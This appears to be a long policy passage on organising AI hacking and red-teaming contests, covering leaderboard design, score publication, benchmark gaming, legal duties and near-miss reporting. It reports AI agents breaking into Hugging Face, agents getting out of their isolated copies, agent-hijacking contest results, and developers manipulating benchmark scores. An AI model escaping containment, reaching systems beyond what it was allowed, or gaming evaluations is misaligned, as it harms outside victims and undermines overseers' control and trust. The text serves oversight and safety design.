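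The Act gives commissions 48 business hours after a bout to report its result and any suspensions to the registries. An AI team could enter another contest long before that, so organisers should report a suspension within an hour, separately from any legal duty to report the incident, and mark it as provisional until staff have confirmed the breach. If staff haven't confirmed it within two days, the report should lapse unless they ask for more time and give a reason.

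## Publishing results and designing the leaderboard

The example contest ends after 25 days, but people can try to climb a public leaderboard for years. When Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute finished their 2025 contest for hijacking AI agents, one entrant was 63rd with 369 successful attacks. Gray Swan kept counting attacks on its *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* and later listed the same person 14th with 659, though it had already settled the prizes. A leaderboard like this has no end date, so the organiser has to limit the danger by choosing what the board ranks and shows.

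### What people learn from a public score

Public scores can warn people of a danger earlier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, argues that published results give outsiders time to prepare safeguards and defensive technology. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well AI models can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, have had some of this effect. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts when compared on the same questions. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that speakers referred to the test throughout a US House committee hearing on biosecurity. Mueller and Donoughe run SecureBio's AI work, so they have an interest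 in the test being influential. Still, without public scores the committee would have depended more on developers' assurances.

Attackers can also read these tables. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 898 hacking tasks, the same tasks OpenAI's agents were later attempting when they broke into Hugging Face. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and the other four each solved at most 15.

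Anyone using that list to plan a break-in would have got less help from the models than their scores implied, because approved researchers had run them with safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88.2% of runs, and it made no progress towards an attack in the rest. A ranking is more useful to attackers when a model with downloadable weights is near the top, since the developer can't keep filters on a copy that someone else runs.

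Developers can also treat a danger score as a target. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes test results as a marketing tool and cites the admitted manipulation of results for Meta's Llama 4. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher score on their test means more ability to attack, or more risk, not necessarily a better model. A table with the highest score at the top encourages readers to assume that the top model is the best.

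Organisers could avoid both problems by reporting only to governments. Google DeepMind's framework takes roughly this approach, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which gave it 43% for transparency about test results. The company aims to tell authorities about models that pose a serious unmitigated risk, but it chooses what to include and makes no commitment to publish its test reports. Officials may then receive a warning that a hospital's security staff never see. Those staff need to know that some AI system can now attack software like theirs, and roughly since when. They have much less need to know which of two leading models is slightly ahead, so organisers can leave that out.

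### Bands, maximum scores and delays

Score bands hide small leads. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack into 16 abilities in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to running the attacker's own code. It tested models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. Public models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 took control of the program, and it did so on only one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 flaws.

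A leaderboard that showed only the highest tier each model reaches on at least a tenth of the flaws would put Mythos Preview in the top tier and every public model in a lower one, which is the most important thing for a defender to know. But a later model that succeeded on all 41 flaws would appear in the same tier as Mythos Preview, and defenders would miss a large increase in danger.

Bands also give teams just below the next band a stronger incentive to improve, because a tiny gain can move them up a whole band. If the top band began at the trigger level, teams would have a reason to reach the ability the organiser is worried about. The top band should begin well below that level, so that a team already in it gains nothing by going further.

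An organiser can set a maximum displayed score, listing every score above it as "at or above" that level and all lower scores exactly. This removes the contest for the most dangerous scores, but outsiders can no longer tell how fast the leaders are improving. The organiser can keep the exact figures and give them to a government institute, which can publish a warning if scores rise sharply.

The exact figures depend on the time limit and on which break-ins are counted. Mythos Preview kept solving more ExploitGym tasks when Wang and colleagues let it run for six hours instead of two. Within two hours it broke into 226 targets, but they counted only the 157 in which it had used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 broke into 210, so the two models were nearly level on total break-ins. Counting only the assigned flaw makes the comparison fairer, but a break-in at a hospital would be just as harmful whichever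 flaw the attacker used, so an organiser checking scores against a trigger level should count every break-in.

Refusals can make a dangerous model look weak. In *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents attacked 13 Android apps, and Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work. A refusal is a good sign about the model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. The organiser should report refusals separately and not count them as failures when deciding whether a model has reached the trigger.

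Delaying scores protects little, because developers usually advertise good results themselves. It also makes the warning out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a leaderboard that runs 3.6 months late will show about half the time horizon of the best current systems. A delay of a few days still gives time to check results. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that small, targeted changes to the data could alter popular rankings, and suggested delaying updates when a ranking proves fragile.

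A longer delay makes more sense for the attacks. Zhang and colleagues found 23 previously unreported flaws while building and running their test. The apps' maintainers had repaired seven and acknowledged another five by the time the paper appeared. The researchers will add each remaining flaw to the public test once its repair is released, rather than on a fixed date. But an overworked maintainer may never repair a flaw, in which case the organiser can publish the score and the general type of flaw, and keep the attack private.

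### How biology and hacking tests handle release

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published all 4,157 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which covers knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. They argued that private tests kept outside scientists from working on ways to remove such knowledge from models. To make publication safer, they asked about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge instead of the most dangerous facts. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

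Publishing the test questions would let outsiders study the problem, but developers could also train on them. A developer could teach a model to fail the published questions while leaving most of the underlying knowledge intact. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model probably can't help much with an attack, and that inference is weaker if the developer has seen the test.

SecureBio published its virology scores but restricted access to the questions. It left some material out of the test entirely because it judged it too hazardous. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the data, according to *Latest from the FMF*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. In 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard with all its scores for models from nine companies, along with results on how well safeguards work. It also licenses tests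 to developers, so it has both commercial and safety reasons to keep the questions private.

WMDP and the virology test both seem to have changed size, so a score on either needs a version number. The subject totals in *ICCU* (2026) add up to 3,668 WMDP questions, 489 fewer than in the original paper. The virology test began with 322 questions, and the July 2026 release has 279. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used only the 107 virology questions that don't need an image and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

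Other biology projects are even more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum was holding back about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats until experts had reviewed the hazards of releasing them. It is also paying for a study of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will see the results first, and its review will determine whether and when they are published. The forum announced this rule before it had any results, so nobody could adjust it to suit them, but the rule also means that the most alarming findings might never be made public.

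Researchers who study hacking usually release more. Lee and Brumley published their code, their test environments and the transcripts of the public models. Zhang and colleagues released everything needed to run their test but withheld the agents' attacks and run logs. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds its private targets, attack instructions and raw transcripts but provides anonymised outcomes for others to analyse. OpenCyberRange reviews each request for access to *PostExploitBench* by hand and forbids training models on the material.

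The difference between the fields is probably reasonable, because a software maker can fix a published flaw faster than anyone can protect the public from a new virus. Many users will still be slow to install the fix.

Private questions make cheating harder, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair. Holding back only some of them is a good compromise. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) released 100 of its 250 tasks and kept 150 private. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions cryptographic commitments. An organiser can publish a hash of the private questions before the test, and an auditor can later confirm that nobody has changed them. The hash doesn't show whether the questions are good, so a few outside experts still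 have to read them.

Withholding transcripts can keep more knowledge from outsiders than withholding questions. METR and Redwood Research could dispute OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in because they had read what the agents wrote. But a hacking transcript can contain a working attack, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be sensitive too. The organiser should let vetted outsiders read the transcripts and publish a summary of what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sensibly suggests giving the developer a limited time to point out errors in such reports and request redactions, while leaving the final decision to the evaluators.

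### Boards that rank resistance to attack

Gray Swan's leaderboard ranks models by how rarely attacks on them succeed, so developers compete to make their models harder to break. Attacks on the top-ranked model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 1,636 of 112,513 chats (1.45%). Llama 3.3 70B ranked last, at 6.48%. A developer that rises on this leaderboard has probably made its model safer to use, whereas rising on ExploitGym means the model has become better at attacking.

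The leading model was still far from secure. Within four days, someone had made it fail on every forbidden behaviour in the contest's first set, and the same eventually happened to every model in each of the weekly rounds it entered. A low attack success rate also offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1.45% chance of success, and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 6.48%, the chance is 99.9%. The leading model's considerable advantage against a single attempt therefore becomes much smaller when an attacker makes many.

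The percentage also counts all successful attacks equally. Suppose attackers get one model to insult people in 1% of attempts, and another to send patients the wrong drug dose in 0.5%. The second model ranks higher, though a hospital would much prefer the first. The leaderboard should show each model's rate alongside the worst thing attackers got it to do, without explaining how they did it.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Gray Swan gave separate prizes for reporting refusals of harmless requests, but its ranking of models doesn't count those reports. An organiser could give every model the same set of ordinary tasks and rank only those that complete, say, 95% of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use a similar check in their test of defensive skill, where a repair counts only if it blocks the attack and the software still works. Their test also carries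 some danger, because the agents have to find the flaws without being told where they are, and an attacker could use the same skill.

Some of the ranks on Gray Swan's leaderboard tell readers very little about which model is more secure. The models in fourth to eighth place had attack success rates between 2.42% and 2.58%. One of them, o3, joined late and faced only 14,724 chats, so chance alone could put its true rate anywhere from about 2.2% to 2.7%. The rates also depend partly on the contest's rules, because participants earned nothing for breaking the same model twice in the same way and so moved on from weak models sooner. Grouping the models into bands would suit this leaderboard well, since it would lose little reliable information.

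Leaderboards that rank models by their resistance to attack can also help attackers, by showing them which model is easiest to hijack. Gray Swan lists seven of the 22 models on its leaderboard under code names, which reduces that danger but also stops customers from avoiding a weak product. The organiser could give the developer a few months to fix the model and then publish the model's name.

### How developers and voters game a ranking

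*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that a few favoured developers could withhold scores they didn't like. Most of its authors work at Cohere, a company that competes on the board, and people dispute how serious the problems were. But testing many versions and publishing only the best score does give a developer a statistical advantage. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level on average.

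On a board that measures danger, a developer could do the reverse and publish the lowest score to stay below the trigger. The paper's first recommendation, a ban on retracting scores, would prevent this if the organiser compared the highest score of any tested version with the trigger. The paper also suggests a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time. It found that 205 of 243 models were no longer in active use on Arena, but the official list of retired models included only 47. On a danger board, removing a model without notice could also remove the public record that it had reached the trigger.

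Voters can manipulate a board like Arena as well. It fits scores to votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of people preferring model $A$ to model $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}$$

where $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two models' scores. Because the board estimates all the scores together, a dishonest vote against $B$ can help $A$ even when $A$ was not in the comparison. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated such attacks on more than 100,000 public Arena votes for 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places if fewer than 2% of the votes were dishonest. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen rival lifted one model from 19th to 4th, though most gains from copies were between one and seven places. All the methods together could raise a model by up to 45 places.

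Boards that use software to score hacking don't have this voting problem, but developers can train on the tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to come first. On a set of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the board averaged raw scores and 22 when it used the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks.

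The mean win rate therefore looks like the better choice, but it has the weakness that Fleisig and colleagues exploited. Without ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Fleisig and colleagues trace Arena's vulnerability to this rule. An organiser who uses win rates should limit how many entries each developer can make, to prevent anyone from filling the board with copies. The organiser also needs the raw scores to check the trigger level, because if every agent became twice as capable, all of them could pass the trigger without their win rates changing.

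### What HackerOne changed after XBOW

HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay hackers to report flaws in their systems, and it ranks those hackers. In 2025 an AI agent built by the company XBOW reached first place in the US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports nearly 1,060 submissions, which the agent produced and XBOW's staff reviewed before sending. The companies had fixed 130 of the flaws by then, while 453 submissions were classed as duplicates, informative or not applicable. These figures don't fit XBOW's claim that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

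HackerOne responded by listing individuals separately from what it calls AI-powered collectives. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins explained that XBOW was a company with several people and venture funding behind it. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* says the ranking would still emphasise how often a hacker's reports are valid and how severe the flaws are. Those measures discourage people from submitting many worthless reports.

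The split made the ranking fairer to individuals but did little about harm to outsiders. XBOW's agent was working on companies' real systems, and one programme removed it because the rules didn't allow automatic scanners. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins advises companies to reconsider such bans and judge reports by their quality. Quality is a reasonable way to judge reports, but a company may have banned scanners to protect a fragile system. An AI leaderboard that uses real targets should give points only for systems whose owners have explicitly agreed to automated attacks.

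A ranking can also waste the time of people who fix software by encouraging teams to submit too many weak bug reports. Zhang and colleagues cite a platform's report that submissions more than doubled between February and May 2026, and some programmes stopped paying for them. Nobody has shown that rankings caused much of this increase, and AI had also made reports far easier to produce. An organiser can still avoid adding to the problem by counting only a team's ten best reports each month and deducting points for invalid ones.

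### Capping and retiring the example leaderboard

Suppose the organiser of the example contest keeps a leaderboard open after awarding the prizes. The leaderboard ranks agents by their time horizon on harmless tasks with planted flaws. The organiser updates the tasks every month, so the trigger level is 33 hours. Each team has done 100 supervised runs. The organiser shows any score above the trigger as "33 or more" and breaks ties in favour of the team with the fewest minor breaches.

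| Team | Measured time horizon | Minor breaches | Rank before the cap | Displayed score | Rank after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 hours | 2 | 1 | 33 or more | 3 |
| B | 37 hours | 0 | 2 | 33 or more | 1 |
| C | 34 hours | 1 | 3 | 33 or more | 2 |
| D | 30 hours | 0 | 4 | 30 | 4 |
| E | 18 hours | 0 | 5 | 18 | 5 |

Team A loses first place because its agent got out of its copy twice, and the team can't regain it by making the agent more capable. The cap hides the gaps between 34, 37 and 39 hours, but time horizons are so uncertain that these gaps may be due to chance.

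Team D has a clean record but still ranks below Team A. It could tie for first by raising its agent's time horizon by three hours, so the cap gives it a reason to reach the trigger. If the organiser lowered the displayed maximum to 16 hours, all five teams would tie on ability, and B, D and E would share first place. That would be better for safety and would reward teams for controlling their agents, but customers would learn almost nothing about which agent is more capable, so the board would be poor for selling agents.

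The tie-break also depends partly on luck. At the tolerated rate of one minor breach per 1,000 runs, a careful team has about a 10% chance of at least one breach in 100 runs, so Team C may be no more reckless than Team B. The organiser could also count blocked attempts to make forbidden connections, which are more common and would separate careful teams from careless ones sooner. Teams also need to do the same number of runs, or a newcomer with ten runs could outrank a careful team with 100.

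If Team E improves at the current trend, it will reach 33 hours in just over three months. All five teams will then have the same displayed score, so the board will no longer rank ability. The rules should retire the ability ranking on that date at the latest, or sooner if any agent reaches the 40-hour harm limit. They should also forbid the organiser from adding harder tasks to separate the teams again, because that would restart the race above the trigger level.

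Retiring a leaderboard removes a target and a source of advertising, but it also ends a public record that defenders could use. Some competitors may not miss it. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced that XBOW had reached first place worldwide and was no longer focused on climbing the rankings. The organiser can keep the old results online in bands, continue to test new agents privately, and promise to publish a short warning whenever one passes a further level fixed in advance.

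## Making the rules hold across organisers, sponsors and countries

When the organiser of the example contest retires its ability ranking at 33 hours, a rival can open one with no upper limit. Teams that want to advertise their agents will probably move there. All the contest's safety rules have this weakness, because each one burdens teams and entry is voluntary.

### How a strict contest loses teams

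Suppose 80 equally good teams choose between two contests, each with $100,000 in prizes. The stricter one costs each team an extra $1,000 in staff time for practice runs, declarations and reports. Teams will switch until both contests offer them the same average return. If $n$ teams enter the strict contest, that happens when

$$\frac{100{,}000}{n} - 1{,}000 = \frac{100{,}000}{80-n}$$

The strict contest then gets about 32 teams and its rival 48, which the strict organiser can accept. But if sponsors divide the next year's $200,000 according to how many teams each contest attracted, the strict contest falls to 25 teams that year and 19 the year after, although its rules haven't changed. If the sponsors keep each prize fund at $100,000, the strict contest stays at 32 teams.

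Real teams aren't equally careful. Under strict rules, a reckless team expects to lose more points and runs than a careful one, so it has a stronger reason to leave. The strict contest becomes safer, but the agents most likely to escape move to its rival, and people outside the contests may be in as much danger as before. A strict organiser may keep some teams because customers trust its results more, but it will also face pressure to relax its rules, as Nepal did when expedition companies complained about its first rule on climbers' experience.

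### A freediving organiser with its own doping policy

A freediver can compete under both of the sport's federations, AIDA and CMAS. CMAS has signed the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook for drug testing in sport. AIDA had not signed it by 2024, according to Zvaritch in *Freediving Doping Controversy Part 4*.

Vertical Blue, a private competition in the Bahamas, ran its 2023 edition under AIDA's rules. Its organiser, Trubridge, believed that doping was spreading and that neither federation was doing much about it. He added a doping policy that banned more drugs than the world list, including benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

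On 4 July 2023, more than two weeks before the event, Trubridge met two Croatian divers, Vitomir Maričić and Petar Klovar, at the airport. He and off-duty police officers searched their luggage. *The CMAS code of ethics and the challenges of safeguarding athletes* (Škerbić, Dikić and colleagues, 2025) lists benzodiazepines, sildenafil and the diuretic furosemide among the medicines found. Only furosemide, which also treats fluid in the lungs, was on the world list. Both divers' urine samples from that day tested negative. Vertical Blue banned them anyway, and both denied wrongdoing, according to *CMAS Provisionally Suspend Vitomir Maricic and Petar Klovar*.

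It was unclear who had authority over the case. AIDA's rules governed the dives, but its president told Zvaritch that AIDA had not known about the search and that organisers should not add their own rules. The Bahamian anti-doping commission took the samples and passed the results to the International Testing Agency, which runs CMAS's drug testing and found no doping violation. CMAS still suspended the two divers provisionally. In January 2024 it fined each €5,000 under its code of ethics and suspended them for six months, but only from CMAS activities. AIDA hired an outside anti-doping organisation and looked for scientific studies on whether to ban the sedatives and sildenafil.

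Trubridge had a serious conflict of interest. An archived web page still listed him as a competitor the day before the search, and Klovar was hoping to break one of his records. He also secretly recorded the divers and published excerpts. Škerbić and colleagues add that the doping policy appeared online only after 7 June, although the divers had registered by early March. Dikić is AIDA's anti-doping manager, so the paper is not a neutral account of CMAS. But its criticism of the verdict is convincing. CMAS used a vague ethics code to punish alleged doping, and accepted a lower standard of proof than doping cases normally require.

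Trubridge, the organiser, got some of what he wanted when CMAS provisionally banned the sedatives and sildenafil after the event. He told Zvaritch that the federations would not have acted without him. In 2025 he complained that AIDA's executive had refused to hold a vote its national members had ordered, and he called AIDA a "safe haven" for doping.

Nobody has shown that Vertical Blue lost divers to laxer events, so the case is weak evidence that entrants drift away from strict organisers, as they do in the calculation above. It is better evidence that a strict organiser acting alone will make mistakes that a shared system could prevent. AI organisers should agree in advance whose investigation counts, publish the rules before anyone registers, and keep competitors out of enforcement. They should also treat common rules as a minimum. If AI contests adopted AIDA's position that organisers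 should not add rules, a cautious organiser could not be stricter than the least cautious members would accept.

### Who could hold contests to common rules

Even a lax organiser needs prize money, models, somewhere to run the event and an audience, and the organisations that supply these can require it to follow common rules. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, already works partly in this way. Winners must hand over their attacks, and the organiser passes them to the software's makers so they can fix the flaws.

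| Who | What they can do | What weakens them | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Pay only contests that follow the rules, and hold back some money until someone has checked the logs | They want a large field and dramatic results | DARPA funded its AI Cyber Challenge and limited the systems' internet access |
| Developers | Refuse or withdraw access to their models | A high rank helps to sell a model | Anthropic makes organisations apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
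| Hosting platforms | Remove a contest and close accounts | Contests bring in users and fees | HackerOne ranks AI collectives separately from individual hackers |
| Conferences | Refuse a stage or decline to publish results | Contests attract visitors and the press | Pwn2Own's disclosure rule |
| Insurers | Charge careless organisers more or refuse to cover them | With few past claims to go on, they may simply exclude damage by AI | The 1996 boxing Act requires health insurance for boxers, though none for outsiders |
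| Governments | Fine or prosecute organisers | They want their own AI industry to lead | State AI laws, which so far concentrate on developers |

Developers probably have the most power to enforce the rules, because the strongest agents depend on a few companies' models. If one of those companies refuses to supply a contest, its decision applies in every country. But a team can download an open-weight model and run it without anyone's permission, and the best of these are only some months behind the strongest models. An agreement among developers to boycott a contest could also break competition law, so it would be safer for each to adopt a standard written by an independent body.

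Sponsors have less reach, but they also have less excuse for not acting, since a sponsor can write the common rules into its contract and promise a sum that doesn't depend on turnout. Venues can help by banning entrants. Trubridge writes that several leading freediving locations have banned divers whom he accuses of making light of blackouts and lung injuries. A venue's ban works even where two federations disagree, but the venue may be acting on one side's account of a dispute, so banned entrants need somewhere to appeal.

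National interests can defeat all of these rules. Chinese hackers did very well at Pwn2Own until 2018, when China stopped them from entering foreign contests and a domestic rival, the Tianfu Cup, began. A researcher won $200,000 there for an attack on the iPhone. O'Neill's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) reports that American officials concluded that China had used the attack to spy on Uyghurs before Apple repaired the flaw. If governments could agree on only one rule for hacking contests, it should be that whoever can repair a flaw learns of it first.

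### What the law requires of an organiser

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Someone who runs a contest with another company's models has no such duty, but can report voluntarily through a public reporting channel that the law required the state to create.

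Even for developers, the law's reporting threshold is high, and few escapes from a contest would meet it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law covers catastrophic risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI says three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly did not fit. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

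Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices matter beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The New York and Illinois laws, like California's, are aimed at developers.

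The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. An organiser who uses such a model in a contest does not normally become its provider. The Act also does not give outside testers general immunity.

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised stronger internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the 31st and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes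 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither account mentions a duty to report incidents or any protection for testers.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation. Companies can change such commitments more quickly than a legislature can change a law, which is useful when AI abilities grow so fast. But vague promises are hard to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) examined companies' earlier promises and recommended addressing underspecified commitments. The new auditors could make the accord more useful for contests by asking each company which hacking contests its models had entered and what controls those contests had.

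General law may apply to an organiser before any of these AI rules do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others, under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation and compensation for losses. The plaintiffs in a separate class action rely on California's computer-fraud law and argue that OpenAI is liable even if its agents acted on their own. If that argument succeeds, a contest organiser whose agents break into a company could face the same claim.

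### Protecting people who test in good faith

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, and an organiser can give permission only for the machines it controls. Entrants therefore take a legal risk if the isolation fails. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. It is also unclear how far the policy helps someone who gets a chatbot to break its rules, which may breach only the developer's terms of use.

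SB 53 protects some people who report dangers, but the California Legislature's analysis describes this as protection for employees, and contestants and volunteer judges usually aren't employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protection further.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. A contest can put a similar promise into its contracts. Before entries open, the organiser, the sponsors and every developer whose model takes part would promise to take no action against an entrant who follows the rules, reports a breach within an hour of learning of it, and keeps no data from outside systems. An outside party that had not signed, such as a hospital, could still sue, so the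 organiser should agree to pay an entrant's legal costs if faulty isolation caused the breach, and buy insurance for this if it is available.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have hurt outsiders but didn't, such as an agent getting out of its copy before the outer barrier stops it. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread ambiguous instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew misread the same instructions and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then set up a confidential reporting scheme for all of aviation, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report to the agency that can punish them.

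Contests need something similar because severe breaches should be too rare to learn from. Suppose ten organisers each run a contest the size of the example every year. At one minor breach per 1,000 runs, they will have about 40 a year between them. If the outer barrier fails in one of every 400 minor breaches, they will have a severe breach about once in ten years.

Suppose a fault in widely used isolation software causes 5% of the minor breaches. If the organisers share all 40 reports from a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one involves the fault. The chance falls to 34% if they share only one breach in five, and to 19% for an organiser who sees only its own four breaches. These figures treat breaches as independent, and someone still has to recognise the fault in the report.

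The natural place to send reports is the shared register of suspended agents, with near misses in a separate confidential file. The deadlines could be:

| What happened | Whom the organiser tells | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches an outside system | Its owner, the model's developer and the register | Within an hour of the first credible sign |
| An attack works on current software | The software's makers | 24 hours |
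| An agent gets out of its copy but the outer barrier holds | The model's developer and the register | 72 hours |
| A monitor, an automatic stop or part of the isolation fails, even if no agent exploits it | The register | 72 hours |
| The isolation blocks a forbidden connection | The register, as a total for the contest | 30 days after the contest |

Besides the register's usual details about the agent, each report should give the number of runs, how the agent got out and what stopped it. The number of runs matters because ten breaches in 1,000 runs are much more worrying than ten in 100,000. If a fault could affect other organisers, whoever keeps the register should warn them within a day, without naming the contest that reported it. The register should also accept reports from victims, since Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, according to KQED.

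Organisers may hide near misses, as divers hide lung injuries, because they fear the consequences of reporting them. Under NASA's aviation reporting scheme, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it. An AI register could adopt similar terms, with sponsors and developers promising not to withdraw support over a near miss reported on time, unless it was deliberate or the organiser had failed to fix the same fault before.

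This protection should be more generous than what teams get inside a contest. A team gains points from recklessness, so it should still serve its two-day suspension after reporting an escape. An organiser gains much less from a faulty barrier, and other organisers urgently need to know about it. Some organisers do save money on isolation, though, and the limit on repeated faults is meant to stop them from using reports to excuse poor work.

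A private register can't protect those who report to it from legal action. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing, but refused to give details. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "every major AI lab" faces the problem. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the number OpenAI gave the state is now in a lawsuit against it. Legislators could make organisers less afraid to report near misses by barring the use of such reports as evidence against the organisers who filed them, while leaving victims free to sue over actual damage and to prove it by other means.

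### Whether common rules favour large companies

Large developers can afford to comply with rules more easily than anyone else. A $100,000 audit would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it would cost five times the prize fund of Gray Swan's Dangerous Reasoning Challenge. Companies that sponsor contests and supply the models could also write rules that exclude awkward testers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law it now wants to strengthen. OpenAI may have learned from its own accident, but a company in its position could also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet.

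The rules should depend on how much harm a contest could do to outsiders. A puzzle contest needs no identity checks, and a small red-team event with invented secrets needs little more than a way to report real faults. Only contests that could produce working attacks or dangerous biological knowledge need the full set of rules. Developers could pay for shared isolation software and practice environments that small organisers use for free. Independent testers and software maintainers should have as many votes on the rules as developers do, and no developer should be able to veto an entrant.

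Strict rules could also drive contests underground, where nobody reports breaches. With downloadable models and prizes in cryptocurrency, anonymous organisers could run a hacking contest that no sponsor or government controls. Common rules can't prevent this, but they can make such a contest less attractive. It would lack the newest models, and winners could not safely use the result to get a job or sell a product, which is why most teams enter. The remaining entrants would include some of the most dangerous people, though many such people would have little interest in a contest that required them to hand over their attacks.

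Petty rules are more likely to drive ordinary entrants away. A student who can't enter because of a missing form may join an unsupervised contest where criminals also recruit. Running an open event alongside the vetted one gives entrants who are turned away somewhere safer to compete.
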